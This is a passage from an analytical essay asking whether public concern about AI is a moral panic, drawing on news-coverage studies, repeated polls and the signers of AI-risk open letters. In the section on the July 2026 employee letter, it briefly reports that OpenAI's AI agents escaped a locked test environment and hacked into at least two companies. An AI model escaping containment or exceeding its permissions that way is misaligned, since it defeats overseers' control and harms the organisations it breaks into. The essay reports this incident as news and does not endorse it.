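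*AI Hype in Journalism*, the introduction to a collection of studies, describes hype as built into the norms of journalism and the rhetoric of the industry. On this view, even a critical article can add to the hype if it takes the companies' predictions for granted. Coverage can therefore contribute to hype even when the articles contain few extravagant promises.

The studies suggest that coverage was mixed or mildly favourable for most of the 2010s, grew more critical towards the end of the decade and became much more alarmed after November 2022. The evidence for the last change comes mainly from one large study of a single year.

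### Extinction and present harms

The clearest figures on extinction come from Allaham and colleagues, who collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Using GPT-4o, they found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of the articles. Of those, 7.24 per cent mentioned an existential risk, a category that includes loss of control leading to war as well as human extinction. That is just under 3 per cent of the full collection.

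Economic risks, including job loss, appeared in 25.3 per cent of the articles that mentioned negative effects, about three and a half times as many as existential risk. Deception and manipulation appeared in 18.5 per cent, privacy problems in 13.6 per cent and discrimination in 13.0 per cent. An article can belong to several categories, so these shares cannot be added to get a total for present harms. The broadest categories give a rough idea of that total. Half of the articles mentioned a risk to society, which covers the economy, politics and the news media, and a third mentioned a legal risk or a risk to people's rights.

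These proportions combine nearly three years of coverage, so they don't show whether extinction's share was growing. The collection also ends before attention to extinction revived in 2025 and 2026.

Extinction was not prominent in the older samples either. Vicsek and colleagues found the threat to humanity in only a few articles. In the sample of Chuan and colleagues, threats of any kind were the main topic of 34 of the 399 articles, and half of those also discussed benefits. Articles in that sample tended to be fairly specific about misuse, job loss and privacy, but vague about threats to human existence.

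A category with a broad name can make extinction seem more common than it is. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by the same three researchers as the 27-country study, places one fifth of the American articles that describe negative effects in a category for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. That category covers both chatbots with weak safeguards and the end of civilisation, so the figure doesn't measure how many articles discuss extinction.

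The dangers a newspaper covers depend partly on where it is published. Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 9.0 per cent of the European and Middle Eastern articles and least often in the African ones, where risks to society were most common. In the six-country study, socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6 per cent of South African articles but only 25.1 per cent of Israeli ones. Conclusions about the media drawn from American newspapers might not hold elsewhere, and even these international collections leave out articles in other languages.

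Politics affects which dangers outlets describe and how they interpret them. In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent compared with 6.8 per cent). A researcher who added right-leaning outlets to a sample could therefore find more mentions of existential risk even if no outlet had changed its coverage.

In the American articles in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, right-leaning and left-leaning outlets agree that AI is biased but disagree about whom it harms. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9 per cent of those from left-leaning ones. Examples in the right-leaning outlets included Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour, while those in the left-leaning outlets included mortgage software that discriminated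 against applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error.

### Signs of panic and signs of risk reporting

AI coverage has some of the features Cohen described, most obviously predictions of disaster. Magalhães and Smit found comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change in all three newspapers they studied. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* reports that words of warning became about three times as common, relative to other language, after the release of ChatGPT. This is an ambiguous sign, because a scientist reporting a hazard also warns people. The growth of unexplained references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" is closer to symbolisation, since these phrases can evoke a threat without anyone specifying it.

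No group is the villain in these studies as the mods and rockers were in 1964, though partisan outlets sometimes name one. Some right-leaning American outlets wrote of AI being used to "push a leftist agenda", and some left-leaning ones wrote of a "far-right agenda". There is also little sign of a general story of moral decline. The nearest thing is probably the worry that people will lose their creativity or human contact. Allaham and colleagues place this worry in a wider category that also includes over-reliance on AI and harm to mental health. That category accounts for 14.2 per cent of the articles that describe negative effects.

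Other features of the coverage fit risk reporting better than panic. Journalists often mention benefits alongside dangers, and many of the harms they describe are specific enough to investigate. Regulation has also become a separate topic. Nguyen and Hekman counted two articles on AI and governance in 2012 and 84 in 2019, and over the whole period 69 per cent of such articles mentioned biased data or discrimination. Magalhães and Smit describe continuing struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens, whereas in a panic most of them would unite against a culprit.

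Media coverage of AI most resembles a panic when the subject is extinction, which journalists tend to describe through predictions and with few details, and least when it is present harms such as biased decisions. But a danger that has never occurred can only be reported as a prediction, and even a careful reporter would have few details to give. The vagueness is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the danger is exaggerated.

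## What repeated polls show about stability, importance and agreement

Polls reflect the public's views more closely than news coverage does. But Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare, because most surveys cover a single moment. A single poll can't show whether concern has risen or fallen.

### Why the question has to stay the same

In spring 2026 the polling company YouGov (2026) found that 45 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. That September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival. Plotted on one graph, the two figures would appear to show a sharp rise in fear of extinction over six months.

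Most of the gap could come from the questions. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause" the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to be concerned about. YouGov also let people answer "not sure", and 18 per cent did, whereas only about 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Some of the gap may be a real increase, since Quinnipiac's poll followed a round of warnings about rogue AI agents, but nobody can tell how much.

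Some changes to a questionnaire don't affect the result. When YouGov first asked about AI ending the human race, on 3 April 2023, the question followed one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics suspected that this had frightened people into saying yes. A few days later, YouGov ran a new poll that moved the question about profound risks to afterwards, listed AI as one of nine possible causes of extinction, and let people say first that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was 46 per cent in both polls.

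In the same poll, more people were concerned when the question named a danger. 43 per cent were concerned about human extinction in general, but 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, even though that is only one way humanity could go extinct. A level of concern therefore means little without the question that produced it, while a trend means more, provided the pollster has kept the wording, answer options and type of sample the same.

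### The jump of 2023 and the plateau after it

The longest regular series of this kind comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-profit American polling organisation. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentages who were more concerned than excited:

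| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Did concern rise again between 2025 and 2026? Pew surveyed 5,023 people in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026, and two random samples would rarely give exactly the same figure even if nobody had changed their mind. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between two such polls is

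1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 / 5,023 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 3,488) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 percentage points. The rise was 2 points, so it could easily be chance. The real margin is slightly wider still. Pollsters give extra weight to people from groups that are under-represented in the sample, which makes the results less precise, and statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) puts the margin for the 2026 sample alone at 1.8 points, compared with 1.7 for an unweighted random sample of that size.

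The 14-point jump between December 2022 and August 2023 is far too big to be sampling noise. Even with samples of 1,000 people each, the margin of error for the difference would be about 4.4 points.

The start of this series is its weakest part, because only two polls measure the level of worry before the rise, and only the 2022 poll is strictly comparable with later ones. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, which may have made AI sound less threatening than it did in later polls. The 2022 poll used the present wording and found almost the same level, so the change in wording probably had little effect. With that caveat, general worry about AI meets the definition of lasting concern, because it rose sharply and was still about 14 points above its old level three years later.

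The national figure stayed steady between 2023 and 2026 because a 13-point rise in concern among adults under 30 happened to offset a 12-point fall among those aged 50 to 64. These groups are smaller than the full sample, so their figures are less exact, but changes this large are hard to attribute to chance. Among those aged 50 to 64, concern rose from 43 per cent to 59 and then fell to 47, which on its own looks rather like a scare wearing off.

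### Two series that dipped and recovered

YouGov has repeated its question about AI ending the human race several times. Its November 2023 poll found slightly less concern than in April. Concern reached its low point a year later, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and then recovered (YouGov, 2025).

| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
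| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | Not given | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

These samples are mostly smaller than Pew's, and the weighting matters more. In the 2026 poll the weights had a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.809, which gives a design effect of roughly 1 + 0.809², or 1.65. The 1,099 interviews are therefore about as informative as 660 from a simple random sample, and the margin of error is 3.8 points rather than the 3.0 given by the simple formula. For the difference between two polls of this kind, the margin is about 5.4 points. The fall from 46 to 36 per cent and the later rise to 45 both far exceed that margin. The rise from 37 to 43 per cent in the spring of 2025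 only just exceeds it, and the last change, from 43 to 45, is well within it.

The polls are not perfectly comparable, since some covered all adults and others only citizens. The question was the third of three in April 2023, but in 2026 it came at the end of a long questionnaire. By then people had rated ten other harms, picked at random from a list that included deepfakes and surveillance. More people were also unsure in 2026. Excluding them, concern was 53 per cent in early April 2023 and 54 per cent in 2026, so the recovery looks complete whether or not the unsure are counted.

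YouGov also draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) leaves out all opt-in polls, citing one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 per cent. This is a good reason to distrust the percentages in any one YouGov poll, but a weaker reason to distrust the trend, because a bias that stays about the same size largely cancels out when one poll is subtracted from another.

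Gallup, which recruits its panel at random, also found a dip. Its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. The 2026 sample had 3,270 people, so sampling error is unlikely to explain a change of eight or nine points.

In early 2025, someone with only the YouGov and Gallup figures could reasonably have concluded that a panic was fading, but a year later that conclusion would have looked mistaken. Pew's figure barely moved over the same period, perhaps because it measures something milder. A person can stop believing that AI does more harm than good, or that it will kill everyone, and still feel more concerned than excited about it. People who moved to Gallup's middle answer in 2025, that AI does equal harm and good, did not have to become enthusiastic about AI.

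YouGov's figure recovered around the time extinction returned to the news in 2025, but there are too few readings to show that one caused the other. The repeated polls do suggest that general unease about AI has been steadier than the fear of extinction.

### Before ChatGPT

We can only tell whether concern has stayed above its old level if we know what that level was, and the polls from 2015 to 2020 are few and scattered. The most useful comes from Monmouth University. In 2015, 44 per cent of Americans polled said they worried that machines with artificial intelligence could one day threaten the existence of the human race. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, 55 per cent did. The fear was therefore common well before the open letters and magazine covers of spring 2023 that supposedly created it.

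In Britain, the earlier level of concern looks much lower because the question was different. YouGov (2023) asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 5 per cent chose robots or artificial intelligence in 2016, and 7 per cent in February 2022. By mid-2023 the share was 17 per cent, still far behind nuclear war at 55 per cent and climate change at 38 per cent. People who say they are worried when asked only about AI may not rank it among the top three dangers.

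YouGov also asked whether the British government should make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. The share who agreed rose from 27 per cent in 2016 to 44 in 2022 and 64 in 2023. Almost half of the increase came before ChatGPT was released, so a graph that starts in 2022 would make the change look more sudden than it was.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018. They found that 41 per cent supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it, while 82 per cent thought that robots and AI needed careful management. No later series repeats these questions closely enough to show how far opinion has moved since. The 2018 results do show that Americans combined cautious support with a wish for control several years before the alarm of 2023.

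### Jobs and present harms

Fear of job loss from AI was still growing in 2026. In Pew's polls, the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026. Gallup, asking about the next ten years, found a rise from 73 to 79 per cent in a single year. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows the steepest increase, from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. All three pollsters found a rise, although their levels differ, as one would expect from different questions.

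Workers' fear for their own jobs changed more slowly. YouGov asked employed Americans whether they were concerned about losing their job, hours or pay because of AI, and 35 per cent said they were in July 2023, 34 per cent in August 2024, 35 per cent in June 2025 and 36 per cent in spring 2026. Since then, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) has reported that 27 per cent of workers told Gallup in September they feared technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Gallup's question was about technology in general, so the increase may not be due to AI alone.

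Present harms worry people most. In spring 2026, 63 per cent of the Americans YouGov polled were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54 per cent about the erosion of privacy and 45 per cent about the replacement of human jobs. Only 18 per cent were very concerned about the end of the human race. Concern about deepfakes has stayed high over the short period YouGov has tracked it. The share who were very concerned was 58 per cent in March 2025 and 63 per cent that June.

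### Worried, but not about AI first

Every month Gallup asks Americans what they think is the most important problem facing the country. Interviewers offer no list, and people can name more than one problem. In July 2026, 28 per cent named the government or poor leadership, 12 per cent immigration and 11 per cent the cost of living (Gallup, 2026). Fewer than one person in 200 gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology". That category never rose above 1 per cent from January to July, and it was also at 1 per cent in December 2025 and in the two readings after July.

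Some worry about AI may be hidden in other categories. Someone who fears that a chatbot will take their job might say "unemployment". But unemployment and jobs together never got more than 3 per cent in those seven months either, so a large hidden group is unlikely.

Almost three quarters of Americans are concerned about human survival, yet almost none call AI the country's main problem. The two results are compatible because the Quinnipiac figure measures worry and the Gallup figure measures salience. Quinnipiac's interviewer names the danger and asks how concerned people are, while Gallup's names nothing and asks about the country today. A retired nurse who receives both calls could honestly tell Quinnipiac that she is "somewhat" concerned, as 35 per cent of people did, and think of her hospital bills when Gallup asks its question. People are less likely to name a problem that may arrive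 in twenty years when they are asked about the present.

The same thing happens when AI is among the options. Before the November 2026 congressional elections, voters polled by AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and a research institute in Chicago, put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as the leading issues. Yet Bull (2026) reports in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 per cent of Americans had told AP-NORC in October that AI was developing too fast.

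On salience, AI therefore does not look like a panic. A panic should briefly push an issue near the top of the list, as happened with immigration in early 2026, when it reached 20 per cent in February and fell to 8 per cent by May. Gallup's 2026 figures show no such rise for AI. They are consistent with a lasting but low-ranking concern, and equally consistent with a public that hardly thinks about AI.

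Low salience is also a poor guide to what would happen after a disaster. The Argument, an American magazine, compares AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the court ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular beforehand, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until it happened.

### How firm are the answers?

Another possibility is that many people have no real opinion about AI and human extinction, and produce one because a pollster has asked. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews in which the same people answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews, although the national totals hardly moved. This is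 what one would expect if a small group had fixed opinions and everyone else answered more or less at random. Converse later called such random answers non-attitudes.

Non-attitudes are a serious problem for the claim that concern about AI is stable. Pew's national figure could stay at about 50 per cent for years while large numbers of people changed their answers, as long as equal numbers moved in each direction. Ruling this out would require comparing each person's answers over time. Pew could in principle do this with its standing panel, but its published series gives only totals.

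Random answers are less useful for explaining away the 73 per cent who said they were concerned. Quinnipiac offered four answers, two of which count as concerned, so people who picked at random would split about evenly. If 40 per cent of the sample did so, they would supply 20 of the 73 points. The other 53 would have to come from the remaining 60 per cent, so nearly nine in ten people with a real opinion would be concerned. Random answers pull a result towards 50 per cent, so here they would make concern look lower than it is. The calculation fails if people without an opinion tend to say "somewhat concerned" because it sounds responsible, and some of them probably do.

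People's forecasts of extinction seem less firmly held than their stated worry about AI. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes an earlier study in which it asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, but the median was around 15 per cent. Such a wide spread suggests a lot of guessing, although experts also differ widely.

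The political scientist Christopher Achen disputed Converse's explanation in 1975, arguing that vague questions produce unstable answers even from people who have opinions. John Zaller later proposed that most people carry several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever comes to mind. On Zaller's account, a person who has just read about an AI system detecting cancer and a person who has just read about a rogue AI agent might answer differently even if both have views about AI. His account also implies that headlines should be able to change poll results.

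In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction distract the public from harms that are already happening. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk to humanity, others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, and others read about its benefits. All of them then rated how much various dangers worried them.

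They found that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater worry throughout. Worrying more about one danger from AI does not seem to make people worry less about another.

The increase in fear of extinction matters as much for judging panic as the lack of distraction from present harms. If a few headlines can raise that fear, polls may partly measure the week's news, which could help explain why YouGov's series dipped and recovered. Worry about present harms seems more firmly held. But participants answered within minutes of reading, and the effect may be gone by the next day. The experiments also measured what individuals worry about, and politicians and editors have limited time, so warnings of extinction could still crowd out other harms in their work.

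### From Republican worry to Democratic worry

A moral panic requires wide agreement that the threat is real and serious, so it matters whether concern about AI is confined to one political party. In the United States, Republicans were once the more concerned party, but Democrats now are. In 2021 Pew found that 45 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 31 per cent of Democrats. By 2025 the parties were about level, at 50 and 51 per cent. In 2026, as Roser notes, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans gave that answer. From 2021 to 2026, concern rose by 25 points among Democrats and by 4 points among Republicans.

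The fear of extinction followed a similar path. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 per cent of liberals in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 per cent. A survey by the research website Clearer Thinking supports the idea of a level period in between, finding in October 2025 that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI.

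The size of the gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on how strong an answer one counts. It is 7 points in Pew's question, which asks only about the balance of concern and excitement. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a gap of 24 points in September 2026, when 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans said the risks of AI were "very serious". Democrats may be reacting to a Republican government that has promoted the AI industry, or they may be more pessimistic about technology in general. When YouGov asked early in 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned.

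In 2023, whether older or younger people were more worried about AI depended on the kind of concern. Pew found more concern about AI in daily life among Americans aged 65 and over (61 per cent) than among those under 30 (42 per cent). YouGov found more concern about extinction among under-30s (60 per cent) than among those aged 65 and over (30 per cent), partly because young adults were more likely to expect human extinction from any cause.

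Agreement on what to do is much broader. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In YouGov's spring poll, 75 per cent wanted more regulation of AI and 4 per cent wanted less. Such support depends a little on the wording. In April 2023, YouGov gave three groups different versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57 per cent in the group shown no arguments, 61 per cent in the group shown the case for a pause, and 60 per cent in the group shown the case for and against.

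A panic in Goode and Ben-Yehuda's sense requires agreement on both the threat and the culprit. Americans come close to agreeing on the threat, with about half of each party more concerned than excited about AI, but not on the culprit. When Quinnipiac asked whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm or about AI agents doing harm on their own, 52 per cent chose human misuse and 33 per cent chose AI agents.

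The new party gap makes it harder to predict whether concern about AI will last. If AI becomes a party issue, Republicans may organise against further alarm, and the agreement that a panic needs would break up. But parties also keep promoting issues long after journalists have lost interest, so the concern might last longer because it is disputed. The level of concern would then be a worse guide to the danger, because people would be following their party as well as the evidence.

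### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. When Pew asked its question in 25 countries in 2025, the median share who were more concerned than excited was 34 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the United States. The share was also 50 per cent in Italy, but only 16 per cent in South Korea. South Koreans read about the same technology, and a danger that crossed borders would threaten them equally, so differences this large must depend a good deal on national politics, the press or people's experience of earlier technologies. These differences don't show which country has judged the danger correctly.

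British opinion is closer to American opinion. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in April 2026 and found that 41 per cent were afraid of AI, 48 per cent would rather avoid it and 24 per cent thought it was positive for humanity. In December 2025 YouGov found that 75 per cent of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. The December 2025 question is too different from a 2023 question about likely causes of extinction for the two results to show a trend, even though the share concerned in 2025 was more than four times the share who chose AI in 2023.

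Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) also regularly measures which issues people consider important. Unlike Gallup, it shows people a list and lets them choose as many issues as they like. In June 2026, 54 per cent chose employment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier and 31 per cent the year before that (ONS, 2026). Fear of AI may have contributed to the rise, but so would an ordinary shortage of jobs, and the ONS does not ask people why they chose an issue.

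## Who raises the alarm and who disputes it

Polls show how far worry has spread but not who spread it. In Cohen's account of the mods and rockers, editors, bishops and politicians raised the alarm. In Ungar's account of technological hazards, scientists and campaign groups do so, often against the wishes of governments and companies. One reason for the difference is that condemning teenagers takes no expertise, whereas it took chemists to notice the threat to the ozone layer. Who raises an alarm is therefore evidence about what type of alarm it is.

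### Where an alarm starts

Goode and Ben-Yehuda describe three possible origins of a moral panic. In the grassroots model, ordinary people are already afraid, and journalists and politicians merely express that fear. In the elite-engineered model, a powerful group deliberately stirs up fear, usually to distract the public from something that threatens the group's position. In the interest-group model, the campaign starts with organisations between the public and the elite, such as professional associations, churches, charities and the police. Their members may sincerely believe in the campaign and still gain money or status from it. Goode and Ben-Yehuda doubt that elites can create a panic out of nothing. In their view, the public usually supplies the anxiety and interest groups direct it.

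Something similar may have happened with AI. The Monmouth polls showed that the fear was already common before the campaigns of spring 2023, so the campaigners did not invent it, though they may have shaped it.

### Occupation, expertise and stake

A researcher can compare claims-makers by coding each one's occupation, expertise, and stake (what the speaker would gain or lose if people believed the claim). Expertise depends on the claim, since someone who builds language models may know little about labour markets. It is also different from fame. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, observes that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk popularised doomsday scenarios, and influenced policy debate between 2014 and 2018, despite having little or no knowledge of AI programming.

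Applied to some of the people in this section, the scheme looks like this:

| Speaker | Occupation | Expertise in AI | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking, who signed in 2015 | Physicist | Little or none | None obvious |
| Sam Altman, who signed in May 2023 | Chief executive of OpenAI | Runs an AI company | Could gain prestige or helpful rules, or face costly ones |
| Yann LeCun, who did not sign in May 2023 | Chief AI scientist at Meta | Leading researcher | His employer avoids restrictions if people reject the warning |
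| An anonymous OpenAI employee, who signed in July 2026 | Company staff | Unknown | A slowdown could reduce their pay or the value of their shares |
| Igor Babuschkin, who signed in November 2026 | Co-founder of the AI company xAI | Experienced engineer | Could gain if a rival company loses trust |

Organisers' labels can't replace this kind of coding. The Center for AI Safety sorts the signers of its *Statement on AI Risk* into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic in the first group and Altman in the second, although both run AI companies and have much the same stake.

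### Six public statements

| Date | Organiser | Request | Main signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | AI researchers, later thousands of others |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A six-month pause in training the most powerful systems | Researchers, entrepreneurs and the public |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Heads of AI companies, scientists, other academics |
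| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Scientists, public figures and a large part of the general public |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | American support for tools to slow AI development if necessary | Company employees |
| November 2026 | Center for AI Safety | Reject Anthropic's claim to be a safe AI company | Academics, writers, campaigners, people from other technology companies |

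The 2015 letter was mild enough for both Hawking and LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, to sign. It mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, and spent more words on the benefits of AI than on its dangers. According to CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge University, the letter followed a private conference funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signers. By the time a magazine for AI researchers printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed, including filmmakers, students and health-care workers. The Future of Life Institute's online copy now shows 11,251 signatures. The share of experts among the signers therefore depends on when they are counted.

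The pause letter of March 2023 asked for much more. Over 1,100 people signed in the first wave, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI (Kahn, 2023). Specialists objected almost at once. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported complaints from four experts whose work the letter had cited in its support.

Even signing the letter was weak evidence of agreeing with it. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), researchers questioned 37 signers, and few agreed with most of the letter or had signed because they expected it to cause a pause. Some wanted to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to hurry regulators or get the public's attention. One doubted that any signer really expected a six-month pause. Counting every signer as a believer in a pause or in extinction would overstate how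 common both beliefs were.

Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, contrasted the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 with the March letter, which had demanded a moratorium. The new statement warned of a graver danger but did not call for a halt to anything, which probably made it easier for Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that the signatories were mostly academics and businesspeople, many of them at Google and Microsoft, but also included a former president of Estonia and the singer Grimes. The Decoder noted that LeCun and Meta were missing from the list.

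By October 2025 the signatories were far more varied. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but so did Prince Harry, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The call has since collected 134,015 signatures. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published the following March, has endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies. Clergy and defenders of the family are prominent in Cohen's account of moral panic, but in this series of statements they became prominent only about a decade after the scientists.

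The July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from inside the industry. A week earlier, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies. A copy of the letter's signer list, saved on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), has 1,134 names, including 533 people who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They ranged from chief scientists to recruiters and sales staff, and included Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post drew attention that September. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 signers a few days later.

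Many employees signed the letter, but they were a small share of each lab's staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff totals, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The other employees may have disagreed, not heard of the letter or preferred to keep quiet. The signatories also asked only for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

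Politicians also raised the alarm more openly after the hacking incident. Lawmakers from several states called such behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

The November 2026 statement differs from the others because its signers agree more about a company than about a danger. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the evening after the statement appeared. Constantin (2026), in *Not a safe AI company*, describes the signers as a coalition of safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The list on *The MisAnthropic Statement* includes both Nate Soares, who has long warned of extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement, so the signers should not all be counted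 as people alarmed about extinction.

The organisers hardly changed over these eleven years, although the signers changed a great deal. Two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, ran five of the six campaigns, so the six statements are not independent alarms. This pattern looks most like Goode and Ben-Yehuda's interest-group model, with scientists in the role that clergy or police have played elsewhere. It only partly matches Ungar's account, because Ungar expected pressure from the grassroots, and these campaigns began with specialists and famous people.

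### Who gets quoted

Most people learn about such statements from journalists, who decide whom to quote. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, examined one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Their search found 2,594 articles. Eleven coders identified an interpretation of AI in 1,588 of them and recorded who offered each interpretation. The researchers then used software to search the same newspapers for speakers.

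| Type of speaker | Coded by hand | Found by software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

Politicians' share is ten times higher in the software's count than in the hand-coded one. The software counted any named person who was the subject of a sentence, even if that person expressed no view on AI. It also missed most journalists, who rarely name themselves in their own articles. The hand-coded figures are a better guide to who expressed views on AI. In those figures, business supplied about 36 per cent of the interpretations that did not come from journalists, and scientists supplied about 31 per cent.

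Human coders do not agree perfectly either. Zai and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72 for the type of speaker. Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. With eight types to choose from, coders who guessed at random would agree one time in eight, so a kappa of 0.72 corresponds to actual agreement of about 76 per cent:

(0.755 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.72.

Kappa was higher, at 0.91, when two of the researchers sorted the names that the software had found, but that doesn't make the software's count better. It is easy to agree that someone is a politician, and the software's error was to count politicians even when they were not talking about AI. Zai and colleagues also report no statistically significant difference between the two methods, but the test value they give (56.2 with seven degrees of freedom) would normally indicate a highly significant one.

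In the hand-coded articles, business people and politicians were the most enthusiastic about AI, while interest groups, citizens and non-scientific experts were the most critical. So before ChatGPT, the powerful people in these newspapers mostly praised AI. The sample ends in November 2022, less than two weeks before ChatGPT came out, so it can't show whether the warnings of 2023 changed that.

### What AI researchers say they worry about

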